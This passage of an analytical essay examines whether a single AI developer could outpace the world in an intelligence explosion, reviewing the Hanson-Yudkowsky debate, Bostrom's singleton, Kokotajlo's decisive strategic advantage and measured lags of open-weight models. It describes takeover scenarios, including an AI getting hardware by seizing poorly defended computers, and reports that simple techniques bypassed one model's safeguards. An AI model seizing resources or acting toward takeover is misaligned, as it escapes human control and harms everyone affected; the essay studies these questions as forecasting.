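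Some apparent duplication is also useful, because laboratories working on the same problem may make different mistakes. This could matter more once AI does the research. To illustrate the weakness of a team of identical copies, Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. A laboratory with millions of copies of its own AI might therefore learn more from a rival's differently trained system than from another million copies. If so, φ would be higher after automation than before. But φ would be lower if rivals had trained their systems on one another's outputs and the systems all thought alike as a result.

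## Can one developer pull away from the rest of the world?

Sharing can speed up research for a group of developers, but one developer might still leave the others behind if it kept its discoveries to itself and they built on one another. In 2008, on a blog they shared, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, began the longest argument about whether this could happen. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and later exchanges. "Foom" is their nickname for a very rapid intelligence explosion that starts in one AI system.

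Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools and to keep the main improvements to itself until it is productive enough to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build rapidly improving tools. Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

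Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether a single AI written by programmers would go suddenly and without warning from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and thought that Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. Hanson pictured this happening in about a week, but Yudkowsky said that two years would be fast enough for his argument. It would be much less surprising for a famous company with thousands of staff to pull ahead over two years than for an unknown project to take over, and some of Hanson's objections apply only to the unknown project.

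### Faster than everyone else put together

Hanson restated his case in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom graphs one AI system's ability over time, with two horizontal lines for comparison. The lower line marks the ability of one human adult with today's tools, and the upper line marks that of all humanity. The system climbs to a "crossover", after which its own work drives most of its improvement, and then rises steeply past the upper line. Bostrom thinks this rise would more likely take minutes to years than decades. The first project to complete this rise might become a "singleton", a single power that rules the world.

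Hanson took the flatness of Bostrom's two lines to mean that the project shares nothing and that everyone else's tools hardly improve while the project's system does. That reading may be too harsh, because Bostrom defines both levels by what people can do at present, so the lines could be fixed reference levels. In that case, a system that crosses the upper line has passed humanity's present abilities, but it has overtaken the rest of the world only if it has also passed any abilities the rest of the world has gained in the meantime.

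Hanson's first premise is that a project can take over only if it innovates faster than everyone else together, which is almost a matter of arithmetic. If a project starts with a thousandth of the research capacity of the rest of the world, it needs ten more doublings than the others to catch up. If its capacity doubles every month and theirs doubles once a year, it catches up in about eleven months. If theirs doubles every two months, it needs twenty months, and if theirs also doubles every month, it never catches up.

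The premise is sound, but a large laboratory has much less catching up to do. If it starts with a quarter of everyone else's combined capacity, it needs only two extra doublings, which take a little over two months in the first case and four in the second. Combining everyone else's capacity also assumes that they build on one another's work instead of repeating it in secret. A developer could far outpace each of its rivals without outproducing them all combined, and that would be enough for a local explosion.

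### Does feedback favour the leader?

Hanson accepts that better software makes it easier to write more software. His second premise is that this is nearly as true outside the project as inside, so the feedback gives the project little advantage. In the 2008 exchange he added that economies contain many loops in which one kind of growth speeds up another, and that these usually add up to steady exponential growth. A model in which two factors speed up each other's growth without diminishing returns can easily reach infinity, but he thought a real explosion would need a loop strong enough to overcome whatever dampens it.

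Equal feedback can still widen a leader's advantage, though. Suppose two laboratories have the same chips, share nothing, and fully automate research that follows the growth law, but one has software twice as efficient as the other's. With Chan and colleagues' average estimates, the leader's advantage grows from twofold to about sevenfold by the time the follower has doubled its efficiency three times. If r, the returns to research effort, were exactly 1, the advantage would stay twofold, and if r were below 1, it would shrink. Hanson's second premise therefore holds only if r is no more than 1 or enough knowledge flows between the laboratories to keep the gap from widening.

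This does little to help a small project, because the same feedback favours whoever is ahead, and the rest of the world starts ahead. A project that starts far behind needs a stronger loop than anyone else has. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) suggests how it might get one. The paper borrows the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. For AI, k plays much the same role as Burtsev's reproduction number. In Yudkowsky's most local scenario, one AI reaches a k above 1 because of a basic improvement to its algorithms that no other project has.

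The first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, shows how much a small difference in k can matter. While k was below 1, the radiation rose and then levelled off each time the physicist Enrico Fermi pulled a control rod out a little further. At a k of 1.0006, it kept doubling every two minutes. One laboratory might similarly pass a k of 1 while rivals with almost the same methods stayed just below it.

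But growth just above the threshold was slow enough for Fermi to watch it for 28 minutes and then shut the reactor down, because a few of the neutrons came out late. If k had been 1.0006 without those late neutrons, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. A leading developer that only just crosses the threshold would therefore gain little before its rivals crossed it too. To pull away, it would have to get well past the threshold before they reached it, or have a much shorter delay in its self-improvement loop.

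### Thousands of modules or a few deep insights?

Hanson treats "intelligence" as a name for being good at many mental tasks. Brains and computers both do these tasks by combining modules, and a system that could innovate well in every field would probably need thousands of good ones. If so, there is no single place to improve it, and no small project could improve so many parts at once. He compares someone who expects one project to invent superintelligence to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal, and who might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry.

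Hanson made an exception for computer emulations of human brains, which he expected to arrive before AI written from scratch. An emulation that almost works isn't much use, so the last step could bring a sudden gain.

Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, the basic design of a mind, and that architecture depends mostly on deep insights. Hanson replied that even twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would make it only about a million times as effective. He estimated that a takeover would require growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings. Yudkowsky rejected that figure. He expected the AI to take some years to reach a critical point, then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it could develop molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. He expected nanotechnology to supply the rest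 of the growth. A million is six orders of magnitude, so Hanson's twenty insights would reach the top of Yudkowsky's range. Much of this disagreement is therefore about whether nanotechnology could supply the rest.

The strong form of the modules premise, that a laboratory must build a separate module for each task, has held up poorly. Developers now train one large neural network that can write programs, translate, and answer questions about medicine or law, and a better training run often improves all of these skills together.

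Hanson was more accurate about content, by which he meant everything a system has accumulated within its architecture. Language models learn from a large share of what people have written, and developers improve them through many small changes to data, training and software. Hanson had hopes for Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts into a database by hand, but it has contributed almost nothing to the success of language models. They learn mainly from ordinary text, much of which is public. That weakens his argument, because one laboratory can take in much of humanity's written knowledge in a single training run, without waiting for a community to build it up piece by piece.

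Game-playing systems provide some evidence on both sides. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became better than any human at Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that AI can discard centuries of human knowledge and do better without it. Hanson answered that he had always expected narrow systems to be able to make quick progress without such knowledge. DeepMind's later system for StarCraft II, a more complicated game in which players can't see everything, did start from human games. Neither case is much evidence about research, where there is rarely an instant and certain way to tell whether an attempt has succeeded.

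The large role of compute counts against Yudkowsky's version of the insights premise. He had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Hanson argued in 2011 that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, and the following years fit that description well. AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, owed much of its success to graphics chips that let its creators train a far larger network than before. Developers have enormously increased the compute they use since then. New algorithms have mattered a lot too, as the 700-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 shows, but many of them came from laboratories with the hardware to test them.

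A project in a basement now looks very unlikely to win, because the largest models need great numbers of specialised chips and a few companies own most of them. Yudkowsky did consider how an AI short of hardware might get more, by renting it or by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet.

This doesn't rule out a local explosion, because chips don't spread as easily as ideas. A rival that learns the leader's best method from a paper or a former employee still needs a data centre to use it. The need for compute makes it harder for a newcomer to overtake everyone, but it could help the developer that already has the most chips stay ahead.

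### The lead of humans over chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main historical evidence that small design changes can have huge effects is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structures and about 95 per cent of their DNA, yet only humans have built a technological civilisation. Yudkowsky also argues that evolution did not take longer and longer to achieve each improvement. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if intelligence became steeply harder to improve. An AI might likewise reach a point where a modest change put it far ahead of systems that looked almost the same.

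Hanson attributes the human lead to culture. Language let people accumulate discoveries and pass them on, which may bring few benefits until a species has enough of the necessary abilities. Chimpanzees could not catch up because useful genes hardly ever cross between species, so the innovation could spread only as humans spread. Later innovations crossed between human groups through imitation and communication. Hanson argues that the gains from farming were shared more widely than those from the arrival of humans, and the gains from industry more widely still, because information leaked more easily over time.

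In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky largely agrees about the role of transfer. China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3, because China could cheaply import what others had already discovered. Without such transfer, the most advanced country should keep getting further ahead if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge. Early humans left the other primates behind because none of their improvements reached the chimpanzee gene pool.

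Christiano objects to the comparison for another reason. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or invent technology, so they may have been missing easy gains in those abilities. Humans could have pulled ahead suddenly because evolution began selecting for different traits. AI companies look for useful abilities at every stage, so they are less likely to leave such large gains for one company to find.

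The evolutionary premise is therefore fairly good evidence that a small advantage can grow into a huge one if improvements can't spread from one group to another. It is weaker evidence that a similar jump exists in AI, and it doesn't show whether laboratories are more like species or countries. So far they have been more like countries, because staff and papers have moved between them fairly freely.

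### Can a rival use what an AI does to itself?

Yudkowsky expected AI systems to have trouble sharing what they learn. If two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it, their later thoughts about apples are, in effect, in different languages. He expected this to be a problem even for two AIs running the same code, and a far bigger one for AIs with different architectures. He thought changes to an AI's own code would be just as hard to trade, since an AI could modify itself much more easily than it could sell the modification to another AI that works differently. In the 2008 debate he concluded that if AI designs remained as varied as they were then, self-made improvements would "definitely stay put, not spread".

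Hanson replied in a post called "Shared AI Wins" that new technologies often start out in many forms, then converge as people learn what works. Early cars ran on steam as well as petrol, and cities once sent letters through pneumatic tubes. As a technology matures, those who stick to unusual standards tend to lose out. He thought commercial AI developers would adopt common standards and share improvements, and that developers who worked alone from scratch would rarely beat them. By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved some way towards this view, partly because open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing algorithms.

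Architectures have converged much as Hanson predicted. Most leading models are versions of the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017, and a better transformer can help with text, speech and images. Yudkowsky's premise was too pessimistic about the sharing of methods.

The record is more mixed for transferring what a model has learned. Developers routinely reuse parts of one trained network in another, for example to let a language model interpret pictures. They can also combine two models by averaging their internal numbers, but this generally works only if both were developed from the same original model. It doesn't work for large models that different companies trained separately, and developers often prefer to train a new model from scratch. A company that obtains another's entire model can run it, but it can't easily extract a skill from that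 model and insert it into its own.

These examples mostly concern improvements that people made. Once AI does the research, some of its discoveries will presumably still be general methods, which a rival could use if it learned of them. Others might fit one system closely, such as training data that corrects its particular mistakes or code that suits one laboratory's chips. A rival would gain less from copying those, but its own AI might be good at adapting them, and Yudkowsky himself doubted that translation problems would hold back superintelligences in the long run. If an AI's improvements to itself stay with one developer, secrecy seems a more likely reason than incompatibility.

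Two of Yudkowsky's premises are also in some tension. A deep insight is often easy to state and useful in many designs, so it would transfer best, and he allowed that major insights might be worth selling. Small adjustments to one system would transfer worst, but a developer would need a huge number of them to build a large lead. Hanson's position has the opposite weakness. If AI depends on thousands of small details, a newcomer can't easily produce them all, but a rival can't easily copy them from an established leader either.

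Yudkowsky sets out two extreme scenarios and notes that their features need not go together. Today's leading developers combine some of each:

| | Extremely local explosion | Extremely global explosion | Leading developers today |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different to trade improvements | Similar enough to trade freely | Mostly versions of one design |
| Number of leading projects | Few | Very many | Few |
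| New methods | Mostly secret | Published or sold | Some published, many secret |
| Main source of an AI's improvements | Its own work | The rest of the world | Both, in unknown proportions |

Even if AI systems shared improvements widely, people might not be able to adopt them. Yudkowsky compares biological humans to a country in which nobody can invest, because a better algorithm for thinking can't be installed in a human brain. In a distributed explosion, all AI developers could therefore stay roughly level with one another while people fell behind the systems they had built.

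### The price of isolation

A team that improves software usually sells access to it, which pays for the next project and lets others benefit. Hanson's remaining premise is that an isolated project can protect its gains only by giving up this money. Yudkowsky accepts this logic for ordinary discoveries. The novelist Stephen King gets more from selling a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers than from keeping it to himself, and he can buy plenty of other people's books with the proceeds.

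A developer has little reason to trade a discovery that is powerful enough and can be exploited quickly. In Yudkowsky's most extreme example, a simple trick leads to superintelligence and nanotechnology five seconds after its discovery. An AI that found it would gain nothing by selling it, even for a billion dollars, because it could have far more by waiting five seconds. He doesn't consider this case plausible, but it shows that how much a developer loses by isolating itself depends on how long the isolation has to last.

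Over realistic periods, the premise holds for a developer that is completely isolated, but it is much weaker for one that only keeps its methods secret. An AI laboratory can sell access to its model while keeping the training method secret. Customers then provide revenue, and even rivals that distil the model don't get the method.

A developer working in isolation also has to keep others from interfering. Yudkowsky said that a two-year explosion would still support his argument. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is "hardly unheard-of". Doing so would probably be harder for a company with customers, thousands of employees and enormous data centres than for the small, unnoticed project they were discussing.

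### How long a head start has to last

Bostrom's argument for a single winner relies more on timing than on barriers to sharing. In past races to develop strategic technologies such as nuclear weapons and rockets, the second project often succeeded months or years after the first. If an AI takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the first project will probably complete its takeoff before the second begins its own. If a takeoff lasts many years, several projects could easily go through it at once.

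Comparing the length of a takeoff with the leader's head start is sensible, but historical head starts vary too much to settle the outcome for takeoffs of intermediate length. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb four years after the United States did, while the United States launched its first satellite about four months after the Soviet Union's Sputnik 1. If a takeoff lasted a year, a developer with a four-year lead would finish before its rivals began, but one with a four-month lead would have rivals in takeoff for most of that year.

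Hanson doubts that nuclear weapons and rockets are the right kind of example. Building either is a huge project with a specific goal, but he thinks a system that could out-innovate the world in every field would need far more innovation than projects of that size can produce. This objection relies on his premise about modules, so it is weaker if one general model can improve at many tasks together.

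Being first doesn't guarantee control. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years but didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A lead in AI might be more decisive because the leader could use its AI to improve that AI further, and because the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability as progress speeds up. In Yudkowsky's local scenario, a late burst of progress turns a seven-day lead into an advantage so large that the leader can shut down its competitors.

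Christiano expects fewer sudden bursts of this kind. In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, he predicted that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one year. His main reason is that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Before anyone has an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, several developers will probably have AIs that are mediocre at it. They will already be using these systems and competing to improve them, so the first excellent system will enter a world that has already sped up.

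This is a strong argument against a jump from almost nothing, the version of Yudkowsky's claim that Hanson found least believable. It is weaker against a lead that builds gradually, because one company's progress can be smooth and still faster than everyone else's, especially if r is above 1 and the company keeps its methods secret. Christiano's prediction is also a poor test of how gradually capability grows, because output depends on adoption.

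Yudkowsky suggests that the difference between a local and a global outcome could be small enough for policy to decide which one happens. He had in mind deliberately giving one careful project enough money, computing power and good researchers to stay ahead, even if open-source projects would otherwise have kept everyone close together.

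## How quickly do AI advances reach other developers, and who can use them?

Outsiders can rarely follow a secret method from one laboratory to another, so researchers measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, while people can use a closed model only through its developer. Researchers take an open-weight model's test score and look up when a closed model first reached it. Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies with far fewer chips than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the lag shows roughly how far a skilled rival with fewer resources trails the leaders.

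### Three months or seven?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares old and new models on a single scale, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

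The lag depends on whether it is measured to the start of paid access or to the release of the model's weights. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day every day since, because no better open-weight model has appeared. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since 23 October, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Measured to that date, Kimi was 52 days behind.

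The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) compares models on a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), but warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

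Other groups have measured the gap in different ways. Epoch AI averaged it on its general index over the first months of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's measurements of how long a task each model can complete. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built furniture. *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

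| Source | Test | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, 2026 average | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attack | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
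| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks matters most here because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so a lag measured on public tests is probably too short. The longer lag on simulated attacks may also be more relevant to AI research, which involves long projects whose steps depend on one another. However, AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it comes from few simulations.

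However, all these figures overstate the leader's advantage over its *nearest* rival. On Epoch AI's general index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. The four-month open-weight lag corresponded to 8 points, so Google's 3-point gap corresponded to about six weeks. If released models are representative, a local explosion would have to start from a lead of weeks.

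### What developers keep to themselves

Released models may be a poor guide to how quickly advances spread. The table dates each capability from the day outsiders could use or test it, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use internally the systems that automate AI research, so a lot of automation could happen without outsiders seeing it.

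Followers hold models back as well. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). What matters is the difference between the two delays:

lag between laboratories = measured lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

Suppose the measured lag is three months, the leader uses each model privately for two months, and the follower does so for two weeks. The follower is then four and a half months behind. If the leader started keeping its models private for four months, the measured lag would fall to one month even though the follower was no closer. A shrinking measured lag could therefore mean that leaders are keeping their models private for longer.

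The figures also can't show how a follower caught up. Catching up counts as spillover only if the follower copied the leader's method, but it may have found the same method independently or reached the same score by a different route.

### How a method gets out

Even an incomplete published account can spread a method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Just learning that something is possible can persuade rivals to work on it.

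A rival that understood a new method on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with it, and longer if it first had to work out the details. Zhipu AI and MiniMax use much more of their compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy finished methods. Leading developers also read their rivals' papers, including DeepSeek's papers on making models cheaper to train and run.

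When researchers change jobs, knowledge spreads both to and from the leading AI developers. Some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a smaller French company. But the leaders can also attract researchers with higher pay. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The leaders may well gain more knowledge from these moves than they lose.

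Distillation, which means training a model to imitate another's outputs, favours followers more clearly, because a leader has little to gain from copying a weaker model. It seems to transfer a narrow skill much more easily than broad ability. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on the answers of its R1 model, one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 97 per cent for R1. On difficult science questions, it scored 34 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for R1.

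Distillation doesn't take much data. About four billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but less than tenfold. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models made this way don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, and cites the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Either way, a rival must be able to query a model to distil it.

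A leak of a model's weights is potentially the fastest route, since the recipient can skip training. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began offering its LLaMA model to approved researchers, someone posted the weights online. A rival that obtains weights can run the model at once if it has the chips, but it still has to work out how to build the next one. Leaks of methods are harder to count, because a company may never find out that its secret was leaked, and whoever obtained it has good reason to keep quiet.

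The economist Edwin Mansfield studied these questions in other industries. In a survey of 100 American manufacturing firms, published in 1985, he found that rivals typically knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally learned in detail how the innovation worked within about a year, through routes including staff moves, conversations between engineers, suppliers and reverse engineering.

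AI advances seem to spread faster than the innovations Mansfield studied. He measured only how long rivals took to learn about an innovation, whereas open-weight developers have usually matched the leaders' scores in under ten months. This may be partly because several laboratories are usually working on the same idea at the same time, so a follower that catches up in four months may have started before the leader finished.

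### Knowing a method and being able to use it

A developer trying to catch up also needs chips. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China.

American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, help maintain this gap. Chinese companies can partly get around them by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because Chinese factories can't quickly make up the shortage, but it is much less sure about the longer run.

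Compute matters, yet companies with a tenth as much as the leaders are only months behind. Comparing two models gives an idea of how they keep up. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about an eleventh of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Kimi scored less than two points lower on the general index. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the time between the releases explains a factor of about 1.7 in the compute difference. If doubling training compute adds 4.5 points, Kimi's lower score explains another factor of about 1.3. A factor of about five remains unexplained.

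Distillation could account for the whole factor if Epoch AI's guess of several-fold savings is right. Better engineering or tuning to the benchmarks could also contribute. The factor is very rough because the GPT-5 compute figure is speculative and the uncertainty in each score is larger than the difference between them.

Some methods help a laboratory less if it has fewer chips, even if it knows exactly how they work. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the large gains in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Most of the gains they could explain came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Many other innovations of the period made only a modest difference in small runs.

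Suppose a leading laboratory does training runs ten times as large as a smaller laboratory's, and a new method halves the compute needed at the leader's scale but saves only 10 per cent at the smaller scale. If both laboratories adopt it, the leader's advantage in effective compute grows from tenfold to eighteenfold. The smaller laboratory might not recognise the method's value, because its tests would show only a slight improvement. Publishing such a method would give the most help to rivals whose compute is closest to the leader's.

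### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview?

Developers can also restrict access to a finished model. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes the best-known case, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but withheld from commercial release. The company gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model.

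The Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. It describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself.

The head start was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to customers on 23 April, and it scores only three points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and planned to publish its weights two weeks later, nearly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 scores five points below Mythos Preview, but Fasano and colleagues judge that it is also strong at building complete attacks.

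Anyone with enough hardware can now run GLM-5.3, and Z.ai can't recall it. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its judgement calls for some caution, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi, which Moonshot released in October, matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks.

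Withholding Mythos Preview kept rivals from distilling it, but this doesn't seem to have stopped Z.ai. According to Axios, the company trained GLM-5.3 partly by letting it practise security tasks in controlled environments, which doesn't require a rival's answers. Any developer that wanted a strong model to imitate could use GPT-5.5 after two weeks. One company's restrictions do little to slow imitation if its closest competitors sell a model that is almost as good.

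Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had already argued in June that restricting access was a lost cause. That claim is too strong if defenders can make good use of a few months' delay. People also disagree about who should count as a defender. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that open-source developers and small security teams need advanced tools too, and that a few companies shouldn't control those tools.

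Once a model's weights are public, cost is the main limit on its use. AISI found that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At list prices, the same attack would cost about $46 with Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

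These restrictions did not apply to Anthropic's own researchers, who used Mythos Preview in their work. Restricted release therefore slows adoption and may slow spillover, but it does not slow the feedback inside the developer.

### What three months is worth

A three-month lag can mean very different things, depending on how much the leader improves in three months. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year at today's pace. Then:

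efficiency gap = 3^(pace × lag in years)

Here a pace of 1 is today's, and a pace of 10 is ten times as fast.

| Lag | Today's pace | Three times as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 1.03-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 2.3-fold | 16-fold |
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 5-fold | 243-fold |

At today's pace of progress, a laboratory that is three months behind can make up the difference by using about a third more chips. At ten times that pace, it would need 16 times as many. To make up the difference with only about a third more, it would have to cut its lag to nine days.

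The same arithmetic applies to other measures. Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can, because the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. If it doubled ten times as fast and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be 256. (Open-weight models are currently improving faster on this measure, doubling every 3.9 months. They would draw level in about eleven months if both trends continued, though such trends often don't.)

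The table assumes that the follower also speeds up and repeats the leader's progress after a fixed delay, which may not happen. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes two gaps that people often confuse. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Nearly all published lags are backward-looking, because estimating the forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

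Suppose a follower is three months behind when the leader's progress suddenly becomes ten times as fast, while the follower continues at its old pace. Three months later, the follower reaches the level the leader had when it sped up, so the backward-looking gap is still three months. But the leader is now 16 times as efficient as the follower, which would need two and a half years to reach the leader's current level. The usual measure would show no change for the first three months of an intelligence explosion, which could be most of the time available to respond.

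### Can a gradual takeoff still produce a winner?

People who expect a gradual takeoff often conclude that no single project will dominate. They expect progress to resemble a faster Industrial Revolution, with many projects sharing technology through trade and theft. Some projects would always be only slightly less powerful than the leader, and coalitions would form to counterbalance it. Hanson made a similar case for expecting rivals to keep up. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) summarises this view before arguing against it.

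Kokotajlo replies that being "slightly behind" in time could mean being far behind in technology. Countries have sometimes dominated others with a technological lead of about 30 years. If AI made technology advance 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would contain as much progress. A leading project might keep such a lead by hoarding its innovations. A decisive strategic advantage, as Kokotajlo uses the term, is enough of an advantage to take over the world, which is much more than having the best products.

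Today's lags are too short to reach that range unless AI progress speeds up enormously. If progress were ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's rate, about a twelfth of Kokotajlo's historical benchmark. If it were 100 times faster, the lead would equal 25 years. The benchmark also refers to technology in general, including weapons and factories, which might advance much more slowly than AI software.

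Suppose the leader has a quarter of the world's AI chips, and its rivals form a coalition that pools the rest. Every member is three months behind the leader. At today's pace of software progress, the leader's software would be 1.3 times as efficient as theirs, and it would have less than half as many AI researchers as the coalition. At ten times that pace, its software would be 16 times as efficient, and it would have about five times as many. A coalition that could easily outmatch the leader at today's pace might therefore be unable to do so if progress were ten times faster.

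Kokotajlo's argument depends on how quickly secrets leak. If progress and leaks both become ten times faster, the lag shrinks to nine days and the leader gains nothing from the speedup. Kokotajlo later concluded that one of the essay's key arguments had an important flaw and offered an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The basic arithmetic of lag and pace still holds, but it isn't enough to show that a lead will last.

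Rivals could well shorten the lag by using their own AI to read every paper, test thousands of guesses about how the leader's model works, and turn a vague description into working code. Current systems already help with much of this work. But AI would speed up this research more than the training run that usually has to follow it. The leader would also be using better AI, and probably more of it. Epoch AI expects this advantage to grow in the next few years, and thinks it could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays fixed.

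The lag could grow if leaders stopped releasing their best models. Rivals could no longer train on those models' answers, use the models in their own research, or learn from them what is possible. A leader that did this would give up revenue from its best model, but it could use the chips that had served customers for its own research. This would become more tempting as that research became more valuable.

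Recent figures don't settle which effect is stronger. Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag on its general index at three months in October 2025, and its average for 2026 is four months. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, and its December results suggest that the lag has stayed about the same since then. If leaks were speeding up in step with AI progress, both lags should be shrinking, unless developers have also changed how long they keep models private. To check whether they have, researchers would need the dates on which laboratories first used each model internally.

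## Can a laboratory reach broad superintelligence without wide deployment?

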